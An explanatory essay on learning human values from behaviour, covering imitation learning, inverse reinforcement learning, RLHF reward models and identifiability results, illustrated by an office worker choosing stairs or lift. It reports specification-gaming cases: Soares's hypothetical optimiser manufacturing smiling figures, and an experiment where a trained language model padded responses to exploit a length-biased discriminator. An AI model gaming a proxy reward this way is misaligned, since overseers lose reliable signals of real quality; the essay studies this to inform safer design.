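# Learning human values from observed behaviour, and how imitation affects the imitator's own values

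## What would it mean for a machine to learn values from behaviour?

Value learning is the attempt to get a machine to infer what people care about from evidence, instead of having a programmer list it. Most of that evidence is behaviour: what people do, which of two options they pick, and what they write. The idea goes back to artificial intelligence research of the late 1990s, and it matters more now that companies train language models on enormous amounts of human text and then adjust them with people's ratings. The two main questions are whether training on behaviour gives a machine the values behind the behaviour or only its surface patterns, and whether imitating somebody's acts changes what the imitator values. The second question applies to people as much as to machines.

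Values are hard to infer from behaviour because the same behaviour can have several explanations. Suppose a woman takes the stairs to her fourth-floor office every morning, although the lift works. She may care about her health, think it wasteful to run a lift for one passenger, or be afraid of lifts. Or she may have no reason she could name, and simply have kept doing what she did on her first day.

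A similar pattern appears in real offices. In *Promoting workplace stair climbing*, Åvitsland, Solbraa and Riiser (2017) counted trips in two Norwegian office buildings and asked staff for their main reason for taking the stairs. In one building, people took the stairs for 93% to 95% of trips up from the ground floor. Half of the answers there mentioned exercise, a fifth habit, 16% efficiency and 7% health. Too few mentioned thrift or fear of lifts for either to get its own category, and fewer than half of the staff replied. People in that building behaved in nearly the same way but gave quite different reasons for it.

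Only some of the items on the woman's list are values. A value here means a standard for judging what is worth doing across many situations. This definition follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of ten basic human values is a common starting point in this research. Among the main features of values, Schwartz (2022) lists that they "transcend specific actions and situations" and that they serve as standards. Health and thrift pass that test because they bear on lunch and holidays as well as on stairs. A fear of lifts is narrower, and a habit fails the test altogether. *Learnt effects of environmental cues on transport-related walking*, a paper on people who choose between stairs and escalators, treats habitual choice as a response to the surroundings that needs only "minimal or sporadic monitoring". A learner that assumes a value behind every act will therefore wrongly infer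 values from habits.

On an ordinary morning all four explanations lead to the same prediction, but their predictions differ when something changes. If the woman hurts her knee, concern for her health would lead her to take the lift until it heals, while fear of lifts would keep her on the stairs. If a colleague is already holding the lift door, thrift gives her no reason to walk. If the firm moves to a building where the lift faces the entrance and the stairs are behind a fire door, the habit would probably lapse.

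### Four things a system might learn

A machine with a year of records of these mornings could learn to *predict* the act. A program that controls the lift, for instance, could send it elsewhere at ten to nine, because she will not be calling it. The machine could learn to *copy* the act, as a legged delivery robot might if its makers trained it on how the staff move about the building. It could come to *represent* the value behind the act, meaning that something inside the machine stands for her concern with her health, and the machine can use it to answer questions about the injured knee or about lunch. Or it could *be guided by* the value, so that its own choices depend on what is good for her health.

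A system can predict a person's behaviour accurately while misrepresenting their values. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes this person simply enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A system that has the goal roughly right, but makes small mistakes about how the task leads to it, could easily score lower. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would then favour the system with the wrong value. Steinhardt and Evans also point out that nobody can fix this by checking the inferred values against the person's real ones, because only behaviour is ever directly observed.

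Copying the woman and being guided by her health can even require opposite acts. The delivery robot has no heart or lungs to exercise, so a robot guided by her health has no reason of its own to climb. It might take the lift and leave the stairs clear for her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this kind of guidance. A human and a robot act together, and the human's standard of success applies to both, but the robot does not know it at the start. The robot watches the human to learn that standard, and may then act very differently from her.

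The gap between representing a value and being guided by it gets the most attention in writing on AI safety. An advertising program could represent the woman's concern for her health very well and use it to sell her worthless supplements. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants that training on vast amounts of human text plausibly gives an AI human-like concepts of helpfulness and honesty, but adds that an AI can know what such concepts mean without being motivated by them.

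Some writers would say that no present machine could reach the fourth stage. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) credits current systems with "acquired preferences" but not "inherent values", partly because an AI's continued activity is not precarious as a living thing's is. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that behaviour can look aligned with human values without establishing that the machine relates to those values as a person does, or that it can bear the consequences of violating them. Schwartz also ties values to feeling. These objections may be correct, but they leave open whether a learned value works as a standard in the system's own choices, including in new situations where a mere copy would go wrong. Experiments can bear on that question without settling what, if anything, the machine feels. In what follows, "guided by" a value means only that the value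 works as such a standard.

### States, policies and rewards

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The office example can be used to explain all of these terms.

A *state* is the situation at a given moment. For example, the woman is in the lobby, the lift is on the third floor, and her knee is fine. An *action* is something she can do in that state, here taking the stairs or calling the lift. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action for each state, or the probability of each action. Hers might be to take the stairs 97 times in 100 unless she is carrying something heavy. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each state or action a number for how good it is. A climb might be worth +2 and a ride 0 if she cares about health, or 0 and −10 if she fears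 lifts. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of behaviour for a system to learn from. One morning's record is a sequence of pairs (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on, each containing a state and the action she took in it.

*Imitation learning* means training a system to act as the demonstrator acted. The system takes in the pairs and fits a policy that gives her actions in her states. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, turns ordinary reinforcement learning round. The ordinary kind starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward; IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, put the difference as one between asking how an expert solves a task and asking why the expert behaves that way. (They class IRL as one kind of imitation learning.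 It is clearer here to keep the two apart.)

In terms of the list above, imitation learning copies behaviour, while IRL is roughly intended to represent the value behind it, so that a machine maximising the resulting reward function is guided by that value. But a reward function is not yet a value. A system could explain every one of the woman's mornings with a function that gives a point for being in the stairwell. That function correctly solves the problem as posed but contains nothing about health, so a system using it would give the wrong advice about her knee and no advice about lunch.

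Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raise this complaint against earlier work, in which, they say, the learned rewards generally have no explicit link to specific human values. Their own model splits the problem in two. For the woman on the stairs it would look something like this:

R(s, a) = w₁ · health(s, a) + w₂ · thrift(s, a)

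The functions *health* and *thrift* measure how well an action in a given state serves each value, and the weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much she cares about each. A learner then has to find out how well different actions in an office building serve health, and separately how much she cares about health, since two people can agree on what is healthy but care about it to different degrees. Someone has to name the relevant values beforehand, so the method could miss a fear of lifts if nobody thought to list it.

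### Why learn values and not write them down?

In 1998, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its surroundings. Andrew Ng and Russell described two uses for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). It could help scientists discover what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising, and it could let a machine learn a skill from an expert.

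Learning values from behaviour is useful in practice because reward functions are difficult to write by hand. Driving is the standard example. Abbeel and Ng observe in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it may be hard to specify exactly how a driver should trade off the things that matter. Most people can list them (speed, distance from the car in front, not changing lanes too often), but hardly anyone can say how many metres of distance are worth one extra lane change. Drivers make these trade-offs constantly without stating them, so a record of good driving contains information that the driver could not have put into words.

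A reward function also carries over to new surroundings better than a policy does. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The woman's policy covers only one lobby and one staircase, so it is useless once the firm moves. A reward function that was really about her health would still apply in the new building, and a planner could work out a new policy from it.

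The work described so far aimed to teach machines skills. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) had a much more ambitious aim, which was for machines to learn human values. Nate Soares wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI far more capable than people. He argued that such a system could do harm while pursuing a written goal. If told to cure cancer without harming the patient, it might steal resources or kidnap test subjects, because the stated goal doesn't rule these out.

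Soares's explanation is that a strong optimiser pushes anything its goal omits to extremes. His example is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a recogniser to detect positive emotion in faces, voices and body language, and then build a system that brings about as much recognised emotion as possible. In ordinary life, nearly everything that looks happy is a human-sized person whose happiness matters. But the system is maximising only the number of things that look happy, and the easiest way to raise that number is to manufacture huge numbers of small animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Soares thinks adding a rule against animatronics does not help much, because the system is still maximising the same number and will take the easiest route the rule leaves open.

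Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in a video, but programmers can build a system that learns to recognise them from labelled examples. Soares considers whether a system could learn to recognise valuable outcomes in the same way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a more recent version of the reason for trying this: people can put only a small part of their values into words, and the rest lies in drives, intuitions and feelings of which they are barely aware.

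Soares did not think learning from examples would be enough. If the examples show happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, the simplest pattern that fits may again be "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness", which would include animatronics. A system that learned the right values would also not necessarily act on them. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this does not turn them against contraception. Designers would have to build the system to pursue human intentions as well as understand them.

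*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 essay, separates three claims that earlier discussions often treated as one: that an AI understands human values, that people can get from it a usable verdict on which outcomes are good, and that it cares about those values. The essay argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, already gave such verdicts well, and that MIRI's writers had expected this to be harder. It does not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. If the essay is right, the harder part of Soares's problem is getting an AI to be guided by the values it can represent. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no proposal that addresses the problem as a whole.

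### Does imitation change the imitator?

The discussion so far has treated the learner as an observer that forms a more or less accurate picture of someone else's values. But imitation also affects the learner's own values.

People's values and behaviour appear to influence each other. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) summarises the psychological view that people drift towards situations that suit their values, and that the choices they make there reinforce those values because people like to see themselves as consistent. Suppose a new colleague starts taking the stairs with the woman on the fourth floor, just for the company. A year later, he may have bought a bicycle and think of himself as someone who looks after his health, or he may have picked up the habit of taking the stairs without coming to care more about his health.

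Imitation may also affect a machine's values, though for a different reason, since a machine has no self-image to keep consistent, as far as anyone knows. Training a neural network to copy one kind of act changes its parameters, the large set of numbers that determine its output. Because the same parameters produce everything else the network does, its other behaviour may change too. A language model that learns to write one sort of text, for example, may become more likely to simulate the sort of person who would write it, and that persona (a character with traits and aims) would show up in conversations on unrelated subjects.

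People can also imitate machines. Suppose the woman buys a watch that counts the floors she climbs and sets herself a target of forty a day. At first the target is good for her health. Then her knee starts to hurt, the watch shows thirty-four, and she goes back down to the lobby to climb again. She is now maximising a fixed numerical objective, as an optimising program would. Using judgement here would mean weighing the pain in her knee against the benefit of the exercise and asking whether forty floors was still a sensible target. Someone who decides by the number for long enough may get out of practice at asking that question, and stop noticing when reaching the number no longer helps their health.

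## How does a machine infer a goal from what someone does?

The most direct way to learn from behaviour is to copy it without inferring the goal. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, does this by fitting a policy to recorded pairs of states and actions, much as an image classifier learns to label photographs.

Training makes a number called the loss as small as possible. When the demonstrator chooses from a short menu, such as stairs or lift, the usual loss for one recorded choice is

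loss = −ln π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the system's policy gives, in state s, to the action a that the demonstrator took. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it falls towards 0. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) derives this loss from the idea that the best parameters make the recorded choices most probable. For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the usual loss is the squared distance between the system's action and the demonstrator's.

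Suppose a colleague of the woman on the fourth floor takes the stairs on 80 mornings out of 100 and the lift on the other 20. A policy that gives the stairs a probability of 0.97 has a loss of 0.03 on each climb but 3.51 on each ride, for an average of 0.73. A policy that gives the stairs a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50, the lowest possible. The trained system therefore takes the stairs 80% of the time, as he does, without having learned anything about why he takes them.

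### Why copiers drift off course

A copier learns only from situations that the demonstrator got into. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain hardly any examples of a car with two wheels on the verge. A copier that steers slightly wrong moves towards the verge, where it has few examples to learn from, so its next error is likely to be larger and takes it further from anything in the recordings.

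Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a simple calculation of how badly a copier's mistakes can compound. Suppose a task has H steps, and the copier picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first mistake. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the copier then loses that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. Summed over all steps, the expected loss is at most about εH². If ε is 0.001, the copier loses 4.9 steps on average in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If mistakes had no after-effects, it would lose only 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

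*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The researchers let the copier act and record the states it gets into. An expert then gives the right action for each state. The researchers add these answers to the training data, retrain the copier and repeat. The data soon include examples of cars on the verge and the steering that brings them back.

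How much DAgger helps depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. If u is the most loss that one wrong action can add when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the total extra loss is about uHε instead of H²ε. On a wide road u is small, because a good driver soon steers back. On a cliff road one mistake may ruin the rest of the journey, and then the guarantee is no better than for plain cloning. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and it beat cloning on both. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method for robots. DAgger's main drawback is that the expert has to be available throughout training.

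Theorists have reached different conclusions about how serious drift is, mostly because they make different assumptions. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case no algorithm avoids the H² growth, even if it can question the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that with plain cloning and the logarithmic loss above, errors can grow only in proportion to H when the expert always takes the same action in the same state and one set of parameters covers every step. The two results are compatible because the worst case allows the expert to follow an unrelated rule at every step, so learning about one step doesn't help with the next.

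Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that when actions are continuous, the error of a copier with a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that would settle down if left alone. Copiers can avoid this by committing to several actions at a time or by learning from sufficiently varied demonstrations. These proofs concern specially constructed hard cases. When Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walker, which also has continuous actions, performance did not worsen as the task got longer.

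The exponential result also applies to methods that infer a reward function, unless they can practise in the environment. Inferring a goal therefore doesn't prevent drift on its own. The learner also needs a way to find out what its actions lead to.

Inferring the goal is still useful because the goal carries over to new surroundings. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a copied policy may fail after even a small change, such as more randomness in the outcomes of actions.

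### Working back from actions to rewards

IRL begins in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* with the assumption that the observed person acts optimally. Let V(s) be the total reward that she can expect from state s onwards if she carries on as she does, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If a* is the action she takes in state s, then for every other action a

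Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where each sum runs over all the states s′ that might come next. Her action, in other words, leads on average to states at least as good as any alternative would. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The immediate reward in s is the same whatever she does, so it drops out. Since V depends on the reward function, each inequality rules out some reward functions as explanations of her behaviour.

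It doesn't rule out many. Suppose the woman always takes the stairs, and both routes end at the same desk. Then the only constraint is that climbing the stairs is worth at least as much as riding the lift. The earlier numbers for health (+2 and 0) and for fear of lifts (0 and −10) both satisfy it. Zero for both routes also works, because then either choice is optimal.

Ng and Russell therefore added a tie-breaking rule. Of the reward functions that fit, their method picks the one under which the observed actions beat the next-best actions by the largest total margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives +1 for the climb and −1 for the ride. This answer is definite, but it comes from the rule and not from anything the woman did. Later proofs show that the ambiguity is general.

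Assuming that every choice is optimal causes a different problem with the colleague who climbs on 80 mornings out of 100. If he faces the same situation every morning and both of his choices are optimal, they must be equally good. The assumption would then imply that he has no preference, even though he climbs four times as often as he rides.

### Matching what the expert achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to act as well as an expert without settling what the expert's reward function is. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum, like the one for health and thrift, of features that somebody has listed in advance:

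R(s) = w · φ(s)

For a driver, the features φ might include which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car, and w holds their weights. Abbeel and Ng add up how much of each feature a policy π produces over time, again counting later amounts for less, and call these totals the policy's feature expectations, μ(π). Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is w · μ(π).

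It follows that two policies with the same totals are worth the same, whatever the weights are. If two drivers spend equal time in each lane and have equally many collisions, they score the same whether the right-hand lane is worth one point or a hundred. So the learner only has to match the expert's totals. It does this in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
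3. Stop if that margin is very small.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the designer can pick a policy from the collection, or the system can mix several so that their average totals come close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the result performs nearly as well as the expert on the expert's own reward function, provided the listed features can express that function. They also state that the algorithm may never find it.

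Even so, the weights can be informative. Abbeel and Ng built a simple motorway simulator, and one of them demonstrated five driving styles in it for two minutes each. In one style, the driver stayed off the road on the right but came back on to hit cars in the right-hand lane. In another, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, crashing into any in the way. Both demonstrations had the same collision total, 0.06. Collisions got the largest of the six reported weights for the driver who was aiming at other cars, but for the driver who was ignoring them, the weight on collisions was only about 1% as large as the weight on the middle lane.

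A count of collisions could not tell these drivers apart, but the algorithm could because it accounted for what each driver could have done instead. This is only one pair of short demonstrations, though, and the theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

A second experiment compared inference with copying. An expert moved around a grid of 128 by 128 squares in which a few regions carried rewards. A simple copier repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. The IRL method needed far fewer demonstrations than the copier to come close to the expert's performance, but it also had a large advantage because the researchers gave it, and not the copier, the list of regions and a model of how moves worked.

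### Allowing for noisy choices

Matching totals leaves open how the learner should produce them. Taxi drivers who average five miles of motorway per trip might drive five miles of it every time, or ten miles on half their trips and none on the rest. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by choosing the probabilities that match the totals and are otherwise as evenly spread as possible. (Entropy is a measure of how spread out probabilities are.) The learner then assumes no preference beyond those that the totals require. When actions have predictable results, this leads to a simple formula for the probability of a whole path ζ, such as a route through a city:

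P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

Here f(ζ) counts the features of the path, θ gives their weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path's probability rises exponentially with its reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely. To learn the weights, the method compares the real drivers' feature totals with the totals the formula predicts. If the drivers covered more motorway miles than predicted, the weight on motorways goes up. Training ends when the totals agree.

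Ziebart and colleagues applied this to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it the start and end of each. Its most likely route matched 79% of the distance the driver covered, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The result shows that drivers behave as if they care about more than time. But the test measured only how well the model predicted routes, and a model can predict well with the wrong values, as in the example of the man who works 99 dull days for the sake of the hundredth.

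A closely related formula applies to single actions instead of whole paths. It describes a person who is *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The person chooses at random when the rationality parameter β is 0, and picks the best option more reliably as β grows. The single-action model that Ziebart and colleagues use for comparison has no β, which amounts to setting β to 1.

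(The two formulas can disagree. Imagine three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. The path formula gives each route a probability of one third. The action formula splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route that branches off alone gets one half and the others a quarter each. In the office, with a single choice between stairs and lift, there is no difference.)

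The colleague can now have a preference. He takes the stairs with probability 0.8 and the lift with probability 0.2. Dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other removes the sum underneath, leaving

0.8 / 0.2 = 4 = exp(β × gap)

where the gap is the value of the stairs minus the value of the lift. Taking logarithms gives β × gap = ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 1, the gap is 1.39. If β is 2, the gap is 0.69.

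The colleague's choices show only the product of β, which measures how carefully he chooses, and the difference in value between the two options. He may care a lot about taking the stairs and choose rather carelessly, or care half as much and choose more carefully, and his record would look the same. Researchers often set β to 1, which makes the size of the reward partly a matter of convention. We also can't infer the absolute values from his choices, because adding 10 to the value of both options leaves the difference unchanged.

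With β fixed at 1, the formula allows comparisons between people. The woman who takes the stairs on 97 mornings out of 100 has a gap of 3.48, two and a half times her colleague's. That comparison depends on assuming that both choose equally carefully. The formula also treats every departure from the best option as random, so it gives wrong results when people repeatedly make the same mistake.

### Learning from comparisons

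Companies that build language models use the same formula on a different kind of behaviour. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes the two sorts of evidence that the usual training methods draw on. One is demonstrations, which are examples of good responses for the model to copy. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning, and it is essentially behavioural cloning with text. The other is comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two responses to the same request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores any response.

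The standard reward model treats the rater as noisily rational, with just two options and β set to 1. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(rater picks A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, the scores should differ by 1.39, as with the stairs and the lift. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, using the same logarithmic loss as behavioural cloning. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

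RLHF trains a reward model to reproduce raters' choices in order to infer the preferences behind them. The model can score responses that no rater has seen, which a list of past choices could not do. However, it estimates only which text raters tend to pick. If they tend to pick confident answers over correct ones, its scores will favour confidence.

### Telling the copy from the original

A learner can also get a reward from demonstrations without any comparisons. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two systems against each other. A policy learns to act like the expert, while a classifier, called a discriminator, learns to estimate the probability that each example of behaviour came from the expert. That estimate determines the policy's reward.

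Santana illustrates one round with made-up scores. At first the discriminator gives the expert's behaviour 0.9 and the copier's 0.3. Reinforcement learning changes the copier's policy until its behaviour scores 0.7. The discriminator then trains on fresh examples of both and lowers the copier's score to 0.5, so the policy has to improve again. Ideally the process ends when the discriminator can no longer tell the copier's behaviour from the expert's.

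Unlike DAgger, GAIL needs nothing from the expert after the initial demonstrations. However, it needs a lot of practice in the environment, which can be dangerous with a real robot. This practice also helps against drift, because when the policy reaches situations the expert never encountered, its behaviour is easy to distinguish from the expert's and earns less reward.

GAIL belongs to the same family as IRL, but it is less clear that it finds a goal. When the imitation is perfect, the discriminator can do no better than give everything the same score, and a uniform reward offers no guidance. The useful product is the policy, so anyone who wanted to learn the expert's aims and apply them in a different environment would need another method.

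Wiliński and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in a way that lets people read the reward. Their method, PARED, reduces every response to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model assigns. One is the length of the response, and the rest measure how much of it falls under each of several topics. The discriminator is a logistic model, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the features, their squares and their products, and turns it into a probability:

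D = 1 / (1 + exp(−weighted sum))

This is the two-option choice formula again, with the weighted sum in place of the difference between two scores. The probability is now about who wrote the response, and the reward is the logarithm of D. Like GAIL, PARED repeatedly refits the discriminator to the model's latest responses during training.

In the main experiment, Wiliński and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 4,000 demonstrations, half for adult users and half for children. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, although the paper's title refers to imitating humans. Another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each trained model's answers against the original model's. With ties excluded and the two audiences pooled, the trained model won 79.0% of comparisons after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 85.8% when PARED's inferred reward was added after the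 fine-tuning.

So the demonstrations contained something useful that copying alone had missed. Learning the reward also mattered. When the researchers instead rewarded the fine-tuned model directly for its helpfulness and harmlessness scores, its win rate was only 73.8%, lower than before the extra training. But with a different small model, Google's Gemma 3, the direct reward did better than PARED, by 75.9% to 61.8%. Inferring how the demonstrations combine these qualities therefore does not always work better than rewarding them directly. Wiliński and colleagues also acknowledge that a single AI judge may favour a certain style.

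The most revealing result came from fitting the discriminator once and then freezing it. Its weights on length were positive for both audiences, so it tended to score longer responses as more like GPT-5.1's. During training, the model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), while GPT-5.1's averaged 532. By the end, the frozen discriminator would rate a random response from the model as more expert-like than a random one from GPT-5.1 about 92% of the time. But the win rate from the Gemini judge was only 58.1%.

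Length had helped the discriminator identify who wrote a response, but it was not what made the response good. Refitting the discriminator kept the average length near 648 tokens, because the discriminator soon treated padding as a sign of the copy. Removing length from the features also worked, giving 83.7% even with a frozen discriminator. The researchers could diagnose the problem by reading the weights. A reward model with billions of parameters may contain the same kind of mistake without having a weight labelled "length" that would reveal it.

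## Why can the same behaviour fit opposite values?

Wiliński and colleagues corrected PARED's mistake about length by refitting its reward to new examples. No amount of data can correct some other mistakes, because two reward functions can predict exactly the same behaviour but reward different things. The ambiguity is fairly mild if the learner has a correct model of how the person turns values into actions. Without one, every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, including a reward function that favours the exact opposite of what the person wants.

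### A perfectly rational commuter

Even if the woman on the fourth floor always does what is best by her own reward function, and the learner is given this fact, it can't work out the function from her behaviour. An all-zero reward still fits whatever she does. Multiplying all her rewards by ten leaves the best route unchanged, and so does adding five to each, as long as both routes have the same number of steps.

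*Potential shaping* is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Pick any number Φ(s), the potential, for each state s. Then, for every move from a state s to a state s′, add to the reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which a delay of one step shrinks a reward. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that the woman gets 2 points for finishing the climb and nothing for anything else. Give the lift a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0.

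| Move | Old reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby to stairwell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stairwell to desk | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lobby to lift | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Lift to desk | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

Judging by the new rewards, she loves getting into lifts and hates getting out, but the stairs are still the better choice. They are worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under both sets of rewards. The lift was worth 0 before and is still worth 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0. The discounted penalty for leaving a state always cancels the bonus for entering it, so shaping shifts the value of every route from the same starting point by the same amount.

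Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) wanted to know which extra rewards a designer can safely use to guide a system during training. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, they proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other kind of change to the reward may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment.

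Assuming that people are noisily rational doesn't remove this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who showed in 2002 that essentially only potentials remain undetermined when the analyst knows the choice rule, the environment and the discount factor. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to more general environments and adds the obvious exception that behaviour also reveals nothing about situations that never arise.

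The remaining ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, but it can cause mistakes when the environment changes. Suppose the learner stores its rewards by action, with 9 for taking the lift from the lobby and −10 for stepping out of it. The firm then moves to a building where the lift opens right beside her desk, so the journey ends without the separate step that carried the −10 penalty. The learner wrongly concludes that the lift, worth 9, is better than the stairs, worth 1.8.

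### What more environments can settle

One remedy is to watch the person in several environments before drawing conclusions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity this can remove. They separate two kinds. *Representational* unidentifiability covers the all-zero reward and changes of scale. They consider it superficial, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same incentives as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. *Experimental* unidentifiability, which new environments can remove, arises when two reward functions that really differ make the same behaviour optimal in the environment where the learner is watching.

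Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Square x may be the only rewarding square, or another square, y, may also be rewarding but less so, and the agent passes through y only when a shortest path to x goes that way. An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, then y is rewarding, and the experimenter also gets some information about how its reward compares with that of x.

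An experimenter who can decide what every action leads to needs few environments, because each one can test many states at once. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The agent first chooses between pairs of states in a knockout tournament, where each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A second tournament finds the worst. The agent then chooses between having another state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. Suppose the building also has an escalator, and the woman likes the stairs best and the lift least. If she is indifferent between the escalator and a gamble with a 70% chance of the stairs and a 30% chance of the lift, the escalator is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (the lift) to 1 (the stairs).

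Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has this much control in practice. They ran simulations in which the experimenter could only place walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point, and the rest were worth nothing. They tried the standard method on 100 mazes, one at a time, with a range of settings. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average.

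The method works only if the agent chooses optimally in every environment. A woman in an unfamiliar building might take the lift because she prefers it there, or because she has misread the sign for the stairs. Observing her in new environments can therefore provide more information about her values, but she may also make new mistakes there.

### When nobody knows how rational the person is

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner can infer without assuming any particular degree of rationality. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's good sense, biases and errors. A pair is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π.

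They then assume that the learner has a perfect model of the environment and knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further watching would teach it nothing. Even so, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Complete knowledge of somebody's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be without some further assumption.

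A machine that has to act despite this ignorance could do a lot of damage. The *regret* of a policy under a reward function is the highest total reward any policy could achieve minus the total this policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues about machines with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

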